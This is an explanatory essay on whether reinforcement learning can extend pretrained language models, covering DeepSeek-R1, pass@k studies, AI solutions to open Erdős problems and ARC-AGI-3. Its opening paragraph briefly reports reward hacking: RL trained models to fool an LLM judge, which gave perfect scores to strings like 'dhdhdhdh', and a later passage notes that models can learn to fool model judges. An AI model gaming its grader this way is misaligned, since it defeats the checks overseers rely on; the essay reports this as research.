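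Scoring each step instead of only the result is the obvious remedy, but Karpathy said this is hard because nobody has a reliable automatic way to grade a partial solution. He said laboratories therefore use another language model as the judge, and RL trains the model being graded to produce solutions that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case he described, a model's reward suddenly became perfect because the judge was giving full marks to strings like "dhdhdhdh". *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar problem with models that graded individual steps.

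In practice, RL often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, even though these arguments make it look almost useless. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests that RL works because the few bits it gets are relevant to the task. Most of what a network learns from predicting a web page has no bearing on whether it can fix a program, whereas all the information in a test result concerns that ability. Ord had similarly conceded that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is hardly worth learning.

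The post also argues that if bits per token were what mattered, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts should beat RL, because fine-tuning computes a loss on every token, but that in practice it does worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those tokens itself, so they add no new information except that the attempts passed. RL uses that information too, and also learns from the failures.

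The post agrees with Ord and Patel that RL needs pretraining. It argues that RL can solve a task when the base model needs only a small change to solve it, and that RL could not teach a network language from scratch. This is why developers have added a mid-training stage, in which the model imitates examples that resemble the tasks RL will use. Ordinary web pages contain few records of an agent working through a long job, and without such records the model might never succeed often enough for RL to begin.

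Ord himself explains the success of RL by saying that it produces depth in whatever it trains but little breadth. If he is right, RL can't replace the part of pretraining that matters most for AGI, which is teaching a model thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind.

### Is imitation a kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel's description of imitation as RL with one-token episodes can be checked with a little calculus. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the true next token. In the RL version, the network samples one token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p, so on average RL changes the weights in the direction

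∇p

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each weight. Pretraining minimises −ln p, so it follows

∇ ln p = ∇p / p

For a single token, imitation and reinforcement learning push the weights in the same direction, but imitation pushes 1/p times as hard, where p is the probability the model gives the token. That is four times as hard for "coffee" in the kettle sentence, which has a probability of 0.25, and a million times as hard for a token with a probability of one in a million.

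The RL figure is also only an average. The network gets no reward until it happens to sample the right token. A developer could make the two averages equal by giving a reward of 1/p for each match, but if p is one in a million, the network would get a million points about once in a million tries and nothing otherwise, which would make training too erratic to work. Imitation avoids the wait because the text supplies the right token every time.

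Pretraining also teaches the network how common each word is, whereas RL with one-token episodes would teach it to write "tea" every time in the kettle example. Always writing "tea" would match the text 60 percent of the time. Choosing each word as often as people do would match it only 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.05² + 0.1² ≈ 44 percent of the time, counting "something else" as one outcome. The variety learned in pretraining is useful later, since RL can reinforce an unusual approach only if the model sometimes tries it.

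Patel wrote that the reward is proportional to how well the model predicted the true token. If the reward is ln p, the two gradients are identical. But then the network doesn't have to try out tokens, because the developer knows the right one and can calculate directly how to make it more probable.

So the two methods are related, as Patel claimed, and their differences explain why developers use imitation first and RL second. Imitation is much better at raising very small probabilities, but it needs a written answer to copy. RL needs only a way to check an answer, so it can continue training the model when the written examples run out.

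### What happened when DeepSeek applied RL to a base model

The best-known test of this division of labour is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied RL without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to reason and then answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format.

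During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When it gave the most common of several answers, it reached 86.7 percent, far above the average human competitor. Its solutions also grew longer, often to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during RL. (Whether the base model could already do these things is the subject of the next section.)

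*DeepSeek-R1* calls this "pure reinforcement learning", but the term applies only to the training after pretraining. The paper says that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from them. When RL began, about one in six of the model's AIME attempts was already correct.

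The run also shows that Ord's count of bits is a poor measure of how much ability a model gains from training. R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers and learned at most one bit from each, so it received no more than two-thirds of a megabyte of information about which answers were right. Pretraining had offered about eight million times as much, at Ord's 3 bits per token. Yet reinforcement learning turned a model that failed most AIME problems into one that solved most of them.

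DeepSeek had first tried RL on smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that RL depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek later applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and this time it worked. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists even better scores for other small models.

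| Base model | Parameters | Later training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | RL by DeepSeek | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | RL by DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |
| MiMo-7B | 7 billion | RL by Xiaomi | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | RL by another team (Oat-Zero) | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | RL by DeepSeek | 22.3% |

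After RL, Xiaomi's model outperformed a model more than four times its size, and the three models with 7 billion parameters had very different scores. Differences in what the models had learned before RL are a likely reason. But different teams trained them on different problems and with different methods, so the table can't show how much of the variation came from pretraining and how much from RL.

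The two rows for Qwen2.5-32B make a cleaner comparison because both models started from the same base model. DeepSeek gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of RL and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The fine-tuned copy did much better. One would expect this from the gradients, since a model learns more from imitation than from RL when good answers are available. But R1 could supply those answers only because RL had already improved a larger model. DeepSeek expects that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

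A little imitation between pretraining and RL can also help a lot. While building R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the large base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning, which brought it to 59.0 percent on the AIME. RL then raised its score to 74.0 percent. R1-Zero had reached 77.9 percent without the examples, so they weren't necessary for mathematics. But they made the model much better at following instructions and made its solutions easier to read, whereas R1-Zero tended to mix Chinese and English in the same solution.

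### What more RL computation buys

R1-Zero's RL training took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75 percent of the computation used for pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Since RL achieved so much with so little computation, one might hope that a hundred times as much would achieve far more, and perhaps make further progress in pretraining unnecessary.

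Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues against this using charts OpenAI published with its reasoning models. For o1, the first of them, a hundredfold increase in RL computation raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent. A hundredfold increase in inference, the computation a model uses while answering, raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for RL is about half the slope for inference, so going from 20 to 80 percent through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. The chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate, as the score rose from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

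Ord then makes a bolder comparison between RL and pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference to match the gain from the hundredfold increase in pretraining between one early GPT model and the next. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, the same gain would take about a million times more RL.

Early RL could still be scaled up with little effect on total training computation because it started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that RL had matched pretraining by July 2025, in its model Grok 4. Ord expected room for perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before RL could no longer be scaled up without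 greatly increasing the total.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but questions the 10,000-fold figure. That figure relies on slopes read from a few points on one company's charts, and a better training method can make the slope steeper. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten in the estimate, so 10,000 becomes 100 and the million becomes 1,000.

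That newer method, ScaleRL, comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as computation C grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 0.40 after 10,000 hours, 0.56 after 100,000 and 0.596 after a million. The last 900,000 hours add only about three percentage points.

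In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Many popular adjustments to the training method changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. Some did move it, and a seemingly minor one, calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A ceiling fitted to one recipe can therefore be well below what RL could achieve.

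The ceiling also applies only to one base model and one set of problems. When Khatri and colleagues used a larger model, the ceiling was substantially higher. This is direct evidence that a better starting model raises the performance RL eventually reaches, as well as helping RL make progress sooner, although a larger network may also be able to learn more during RL.

Most RL runs stop long before the curve flattens, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Up to that point, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. In mathematics, predictions from both fits were reliable for up to twice the computation they were based on, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Ord estimates that matching a new generation of GPT would take a million-fold increase in computation. That is about twenty doublings, so the estimate could be wrong by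 a very large factor in either direction.

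## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning (RL) run made a base model far better at AIME problems, but the scores alone don't show whether it can now solve problems it never could before. Perhaps the base model could already solve most of them once in every fifty tries, and RL only made it reliable. If RL never does more than that, pretraining limits which problems the model can solve, and someone who thinks imitation can't lead to AGI has little reason to be impressed by RL. But if RL can create new abilities, later training can fill gaps that pretraining leaves.

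### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each problem on a test in 1 percent of its attempts. After RL, it solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the others.

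| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

In this invented case, RL made the model reliable on half the problems and useless on the rest. A user who wants one answer is much better off with the RL version, but the base model catches up at about 69 attempts and solves nearly all the problems with 256. Researchers say that RL "sharpens" a model when it only raises the frequency of good answers that the base model already gives.

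Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models can overtake their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and problems with images when both get many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1, with versions that other teams had trained by RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt on all six sets of problems, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

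The team also ran RL themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The model's single-attempt success rate on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 steadily fell. The six RL algorithms they tried gave similar results. With each, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL had not even taught the model to reliably solve every problem the base model could occasionally solve.

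Yue and colleagues then checked whether the solutions were new. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the RL model solved. For two of these problems, they calculated how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions, and found them typical of its most probable output. Two problems is a very small sample, but the result fits the sharpening view.

Imitating a stronger model, unlike RL, expanded what a model could do. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. This result complicates the case against imitation.

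### Lucky guesses, short training and very large k

A model can get a mathematics problem right by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. A program that guesses at random on an AIME problem has a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose answers vary a lot could therefore score well when given many attempts, even if it can solve few of the problems.

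Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that models can guess right answers, and read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. The base models also overtook the RL models in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the required tests. So guessing alone doesn't explain why base models overtake RL models, but a dozen AIME problems are too few to rule out that it exaggerates the effect.

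Another criticism is that the RL runs were too short. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would make a model surpass its base model, and limited their conclusion to "current" methods. But in their run pass@256 got worse as training went on, so training longer with the same method would probably not have helped.

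The best-known attempt to do better is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), whose supporters say that training has to be more varied as well as longer. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, they believe that with new kinds of reasoning task and enough time, RL can lead a model to really new solutions and then reinforce them. The survey also describes the opposing view, held by researchers who argue that RL never picks a token outside the base model's distribution and so can't expand what the model can do.

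The claim that "the base model could already do it" only means something with a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so it could eventually produce any possible text, including proofs that no one has found. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million tries. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, called pass@256, is about 0.03 percent. If RL then raises its success rate to one half, a researcher who stops at 256 attempts will see a new ability, while one who runs ten million will see an existing ability made more reliable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they chose limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic.

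Performance at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each problem, matters in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer. A person who asks for legal advice has no use for 256 replies if only one is correct and they can't tell which. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can easily discard the 255 failures, so for them a model that no longer finds rare solutions has become worse.

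### Experiments in which models go beyond their base

If RL both adds and removes abilities, pass@k shows only the net change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a study of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), measures the gains and losses separately. The researchers took problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them as RL went on. A noticeable share became solvable, including on a benchmark that wasn't used in training. But the model also became unable to solve a growing number of problems it had solved before, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

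Some of the gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts, even with no training in between. This objection doesn't apply to the study's other experiment, which compares totals over whole benchmarks. The researchers restricted RL updates to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 then rose above that of its base model on difficult benchmarks. This suggests that the narrowing comes largely from continued practice on problems the model can already solve.

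Sharpening can also produce what looks like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points to how errors compound over a long solution, the same arithmetic behind LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Suppose a solution takes 50 independent steps and the base model gets each right 70 percent of the time. It completes the solution about once in 56 million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy per step to 95 percent, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts. The model can then solve a problem that the base model would almost never solve, without having learned any new kind of step.

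A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time almost never solves a 50-step problem, so it can't learn by practising on one, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce. But it solves a 10-step problem about 3 percent of the time, which is enough to start with. Once it is reliable on short problems, it will sometimes succeed on longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a remedy of this kind, in which training moves through a planned sequence of tasks.

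Other experiments test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. For example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to shift each letter three places in the alphabet, but not to do one after the other. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in which models seem to have learned through RL to combine skills from pretraining. This would help with a weakness of imitation, since the small models that Abreu and colleagues trained knew nearly all the separate facts but often failed to connect them. How far RL can teach an entirely new skill remains unclear. The 2026 paper also cites a proof that, in many cases, RL can't succeed unless the base model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

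Researchers have also looked inside the networks, and their results seem to conflict. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the model's final answers without reshaping the internal signals that accompany mistakes in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are interpretable patterns of internal activity, and scored how strongly each was involved in reasoning. Most of the features that RL strengthened were already present in the base model, but thirteen rose from scores near zero early in RL to clearly positive ones by the end. The paper concludes that RL built these thirteen from scratch.

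Both could be right, since the paper on arithmetic covers one narrow ability and RL may change only some parts of a network. The claim about the thirteen features is also stronger than the measurement supports, because a feature can exist in a base model but play no part in reasoning until RL trains the model to use it.

According to the *Reward Modeling* survey, the current consensus is that RL improves a model's performance on problems it can already solve, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. This view fits the experiments better than either extreme. It also means the limit isn't fixed, because each gain moves it a little further. None of this shows how far the process can go, and the largest model Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics was about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's.

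### Solutions to open problems

Problems that no person has solved are a harder test, because a model can't have read the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes such a test, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. The test has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open that August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. He had previously criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

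A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

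One of the five was a 1931 question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best general construction had brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

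Astra can't have memorised these solutions, because they all came after the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested, which is June 2026 (Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The results therefore refute the strict claim that a system trained first on human text can only repeat what people have already written.

These results are weaker evidence against a ceiling set by the base model, because Epoch AI tested only finished models. To show that RL took Astra past its base model, one would have to run the base model on the same conjectures with the same budget. Still, each of the two solutions in the scored run took Astra about 15 hours. Because errors compound over many steps, a model needs either very reliable steps or an enormous number of attempts to finish work of that length. It would be surprising if a base model managed it in a few hundred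 attempts.

The solutions may also be less novel than their fame suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem is often a new arrangement of existing ideas, and that experts need time to tell whether it is more than that. Astra could also consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Scientific American reports that one of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 settled a long-standing question in group theory. It stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge, until he and colleagues studied it and found it less novel than it first appeared. But Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. People also do much of their own research by rearranging known ideas, so doing the same hardly counts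 against a model.

### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI made a much larger claim on October 6, 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

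By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

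The strongest support comes from Epoch AI's list of 68 problems, which existed before the release. By October 29, 17 of them had solutions, many from OpenAI's manuscripts, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs. A list fixed in advance also shows how often models fail. OpenAI hasn't published the thousands of other problems its model failed on, though Sutherland has asked it to, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

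Lean proofs have a limit too, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a person has to check that this statement is the one people care about. OpenAI's most famous result is its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI also claims to have solved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examines it, so that claim can't yet count as evidence.

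### Why the discoveries don't separate pretraining, RL and search

A system that solves an open problem draws on pretraining, RL and the computation it spends searching for an answer. OpenAI's chief scientist links the company's first important mathematical results to a better base model, which would be evidence for the importance of pretraining. But OpenAI says Astra came from large investments in both pretraining and RL, so we can't tell which mattered more by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero.

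Search clearly contributed, since extra attempts raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom spent about $20,000 on the scored run and over $220,000 on all attempts. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts but proved two others in only one attempt in three. More search didn't always help, though, since all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed.

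The effort on Navier–Stokes was far larger. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and could build on one another's work, so these weren't the independent attempts that pass@k counts. The result shows what a model can do with a very large search, but little about what it could do alone. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem also allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

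How much pretraining and RL each contributed matters less to whether pretraining is a dead end than the fact that the combination works. The Lean proofs are evidence against the view that starting with human text rules out discovery, whichever part of the system deserves the credit. Crediting RL alone would require showing that a weaker base model does as well with the same RL and search.

### Work that no program can check

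As Patel reconstructs it, Sutton's objection is that RL on language models still depends on the people who build the practice environments. This is correct, but the dependence is less limiting than it seems, because a check that people designed limits the answers only if those people had to know them in advance. For example, people wrote Lean and the statements of Erdős's conjectures, and Lean still accepts proofs that no person had thought of.

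The more serious limit is that RL with verifiable rewards improves only what the check measures. A proof checker tests whether an argument is valid, but not whether it is clear or interesting. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what it rewarded, but its models' mathematics looks much like what such training would produce. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but could learn very little from it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem of his so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have binned it. Others had better experiences, and one told journalists that the papers he read cited earlier work well.

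First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes closer to testing whether such skills carry over to work without an automatic check. In its second round, the organisers gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and expert referees graded the written proofs without knowing their source. The referees judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Scientific American called the models useful but "deeply flawed" assistants. Their ability therefore extends beyond Lean, but written mathematics is still very close to what a program can check.

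Models are further from choosing what to work on than from solving problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds them, and that finding them is the harder part in much of mathematics. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when journalists asked about this. Nobody has a reliable way to automatically score whether a question was worth asking.

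Results in mathematics can't show how well RL training carries over to law, teaching or management. To test this, researchers could train a model with RL only on mathematics and programming, then have lawyers or teachers compare its work with that of the same model without RL, without being told which model produced which. If the training carried over, developers could keep improving models at most cognitive work using only tasks that can be checked automatically. If it didn't, they would have to rely on human raters, who are slow and expensive, or on other models as judges, which a model can learn to fool during training.

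## Learning after training ends

Today's models finish all their training before people start using them, and their weights stay fixed after that. A lawyer who spends an afternoon explaining to a model how her firm drafts contracts has to explain it again in the next conversation, unless someone saved the explanation as text or trained the model on it. In his reconstruction of Sutton's view, Patel points out that most of an LLM's computation goes into running it for users, and that the model learns nothing during that time. Continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns during use, would fix this.

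### The "big world" argument

Sutton told Patel that people become useful in a job by getting to know their particular part of the world, such as what their clients want and how their company works, rather than what the average person likes. The world is too big for anyone to have taught them all of this in advance, an idea Sutton calls the big world hypothesis. As he sees it, the dream behind LLMs is to teach a model everything beforehand so that it never has to learn on the job.

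It is hard to dispute that pretraining leaves out some of what a model would need to know at work. A larger run wouldn't cover a client who signed up last week, and people never write down much of what they learn on the job.

The big world argument supports adding continual learning to pretrained models at least as well as it supports replacing them. Patel concludes, on Sutton's behalf, that once a new architecture can learn on the job, developers won't need a special training phase, because the agent will learn as it goes, as animals do. But the size of the world doesn't make a training phase unnecessary. Medical school can't teach everything a doctor will need to know, and hospitals still prefer doctors who went to one. Sutton also expects later agents to start as copies of an agent that has already learned a lot, and for those copies the first agent's life serves as a training phase.

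A model can store what it learns during use in its input, in files outside the model or in its weights. Sutton favours the weights.

### What fits in the context window

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. Models adapt to this text without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Talkie did so when it wrote small Python programs after seeing a few examples. This ability emerged without developers designing it, because using the earlier parts of a long text helps a network predict the later parts. Patel takes this as a sign that if information could pass from one window to the next, models could learn to use it just as flexibly.

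The context window's main limitation is its size. If an employee reads and hears 50,000 words a day, or about 65,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens would hold about 15 working days of text. When the text outgrows the window, the software around the model, known as the harness, has to drop or summarise some of it. When the conversation ends, the model loses anything that wasn't saved.

### ARC-AGI-3 and memory within a task

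The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows that how much information a harness lets a model keep can make an enormous difference to its performance. The benchmark consists of small, unfamiliar turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, all of which people can solve. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that learns such games, explains that later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

The score measures how quickly a player learns. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each level is scored by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25 percent. The formula penalizes extra actions so heavily that the average human tester scored only about 48 percent on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate.

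Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced part of the problem to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model's history summarised instead of cut off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

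ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same comparison for the next model, on games that developers can't see. Under the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. A second harness preserved its reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
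| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning effort | semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its history preserved and its reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort when it had to rely on its own notes. At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Patel lists poor sample efficiency among the basic gaps in LLMs, meaning that they need far more examples than a person does. These results show that the gap can disappear within a task, though only after pretraining on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

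The model matters as well as its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent under the standard harness, so Astra improved greatly even without the extra help. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that score with Astra's 99.9 percent, as many news reports did, because the two scores come from different harnesses. Astra also took unusually good notes. In one game it invented a shorthand for the state of the board and its own plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

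None of this memory had to last beyond a single game, so *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting within a task rather than across tasks. The scores don't show whether playing fifty games made Astra any quicker at the next one, or whether it would still know the first game's rules a month later. One could test for the speedup by shuffling the games, letting a model keep its notes throughout, and checking whether it needs fewer actions on later games. The rules of a game also fit easily on a page of notes, while the knowledge needed for a profession may not.

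### Notes that outlast the task

An agent can save notes as files to look up in later tasks, and it can also save working programs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that stores programs it has checked and reuses them without changing its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on what happens if nobody finds a better method, argues that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

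*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well this works under conditions closer to those of a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent maintains the processor design used in a company's chips. It first lists the bug fixes that affect the chips, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, shows a security reviewer that the result is safe, and writes a notice for customers. The agent's weights stay frozen, but it can carry notes and procedures between assignments and between tasks.

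The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. This looks like poor learning, but the scoring makes it hard to tell. An agent that fails an assignment doesn't get to attempt the later ones in that task, and they all count as failures. Suppose a system passes 76 percent of the assignments it attempts and learns nothing from any of them. It completes

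(0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵) / 5 ≈ 47 percent

of all assignments and finishes 0.76⁵ ≈ 25 percent of the tasks, which is close to what the best system did. The assignments get harder as they go on, though, so a steady pass rate could also hide some learning. Running the same agents with their notes erased before each assignment would separate the two.

Notes can fail even when they contain the right information, because the agent has to know when to look. A note from March that a client hates phone calls does no good in October unless something prompts the agent to search for it before suggesting a call.

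### Byrnes's argument that notes can't be enough

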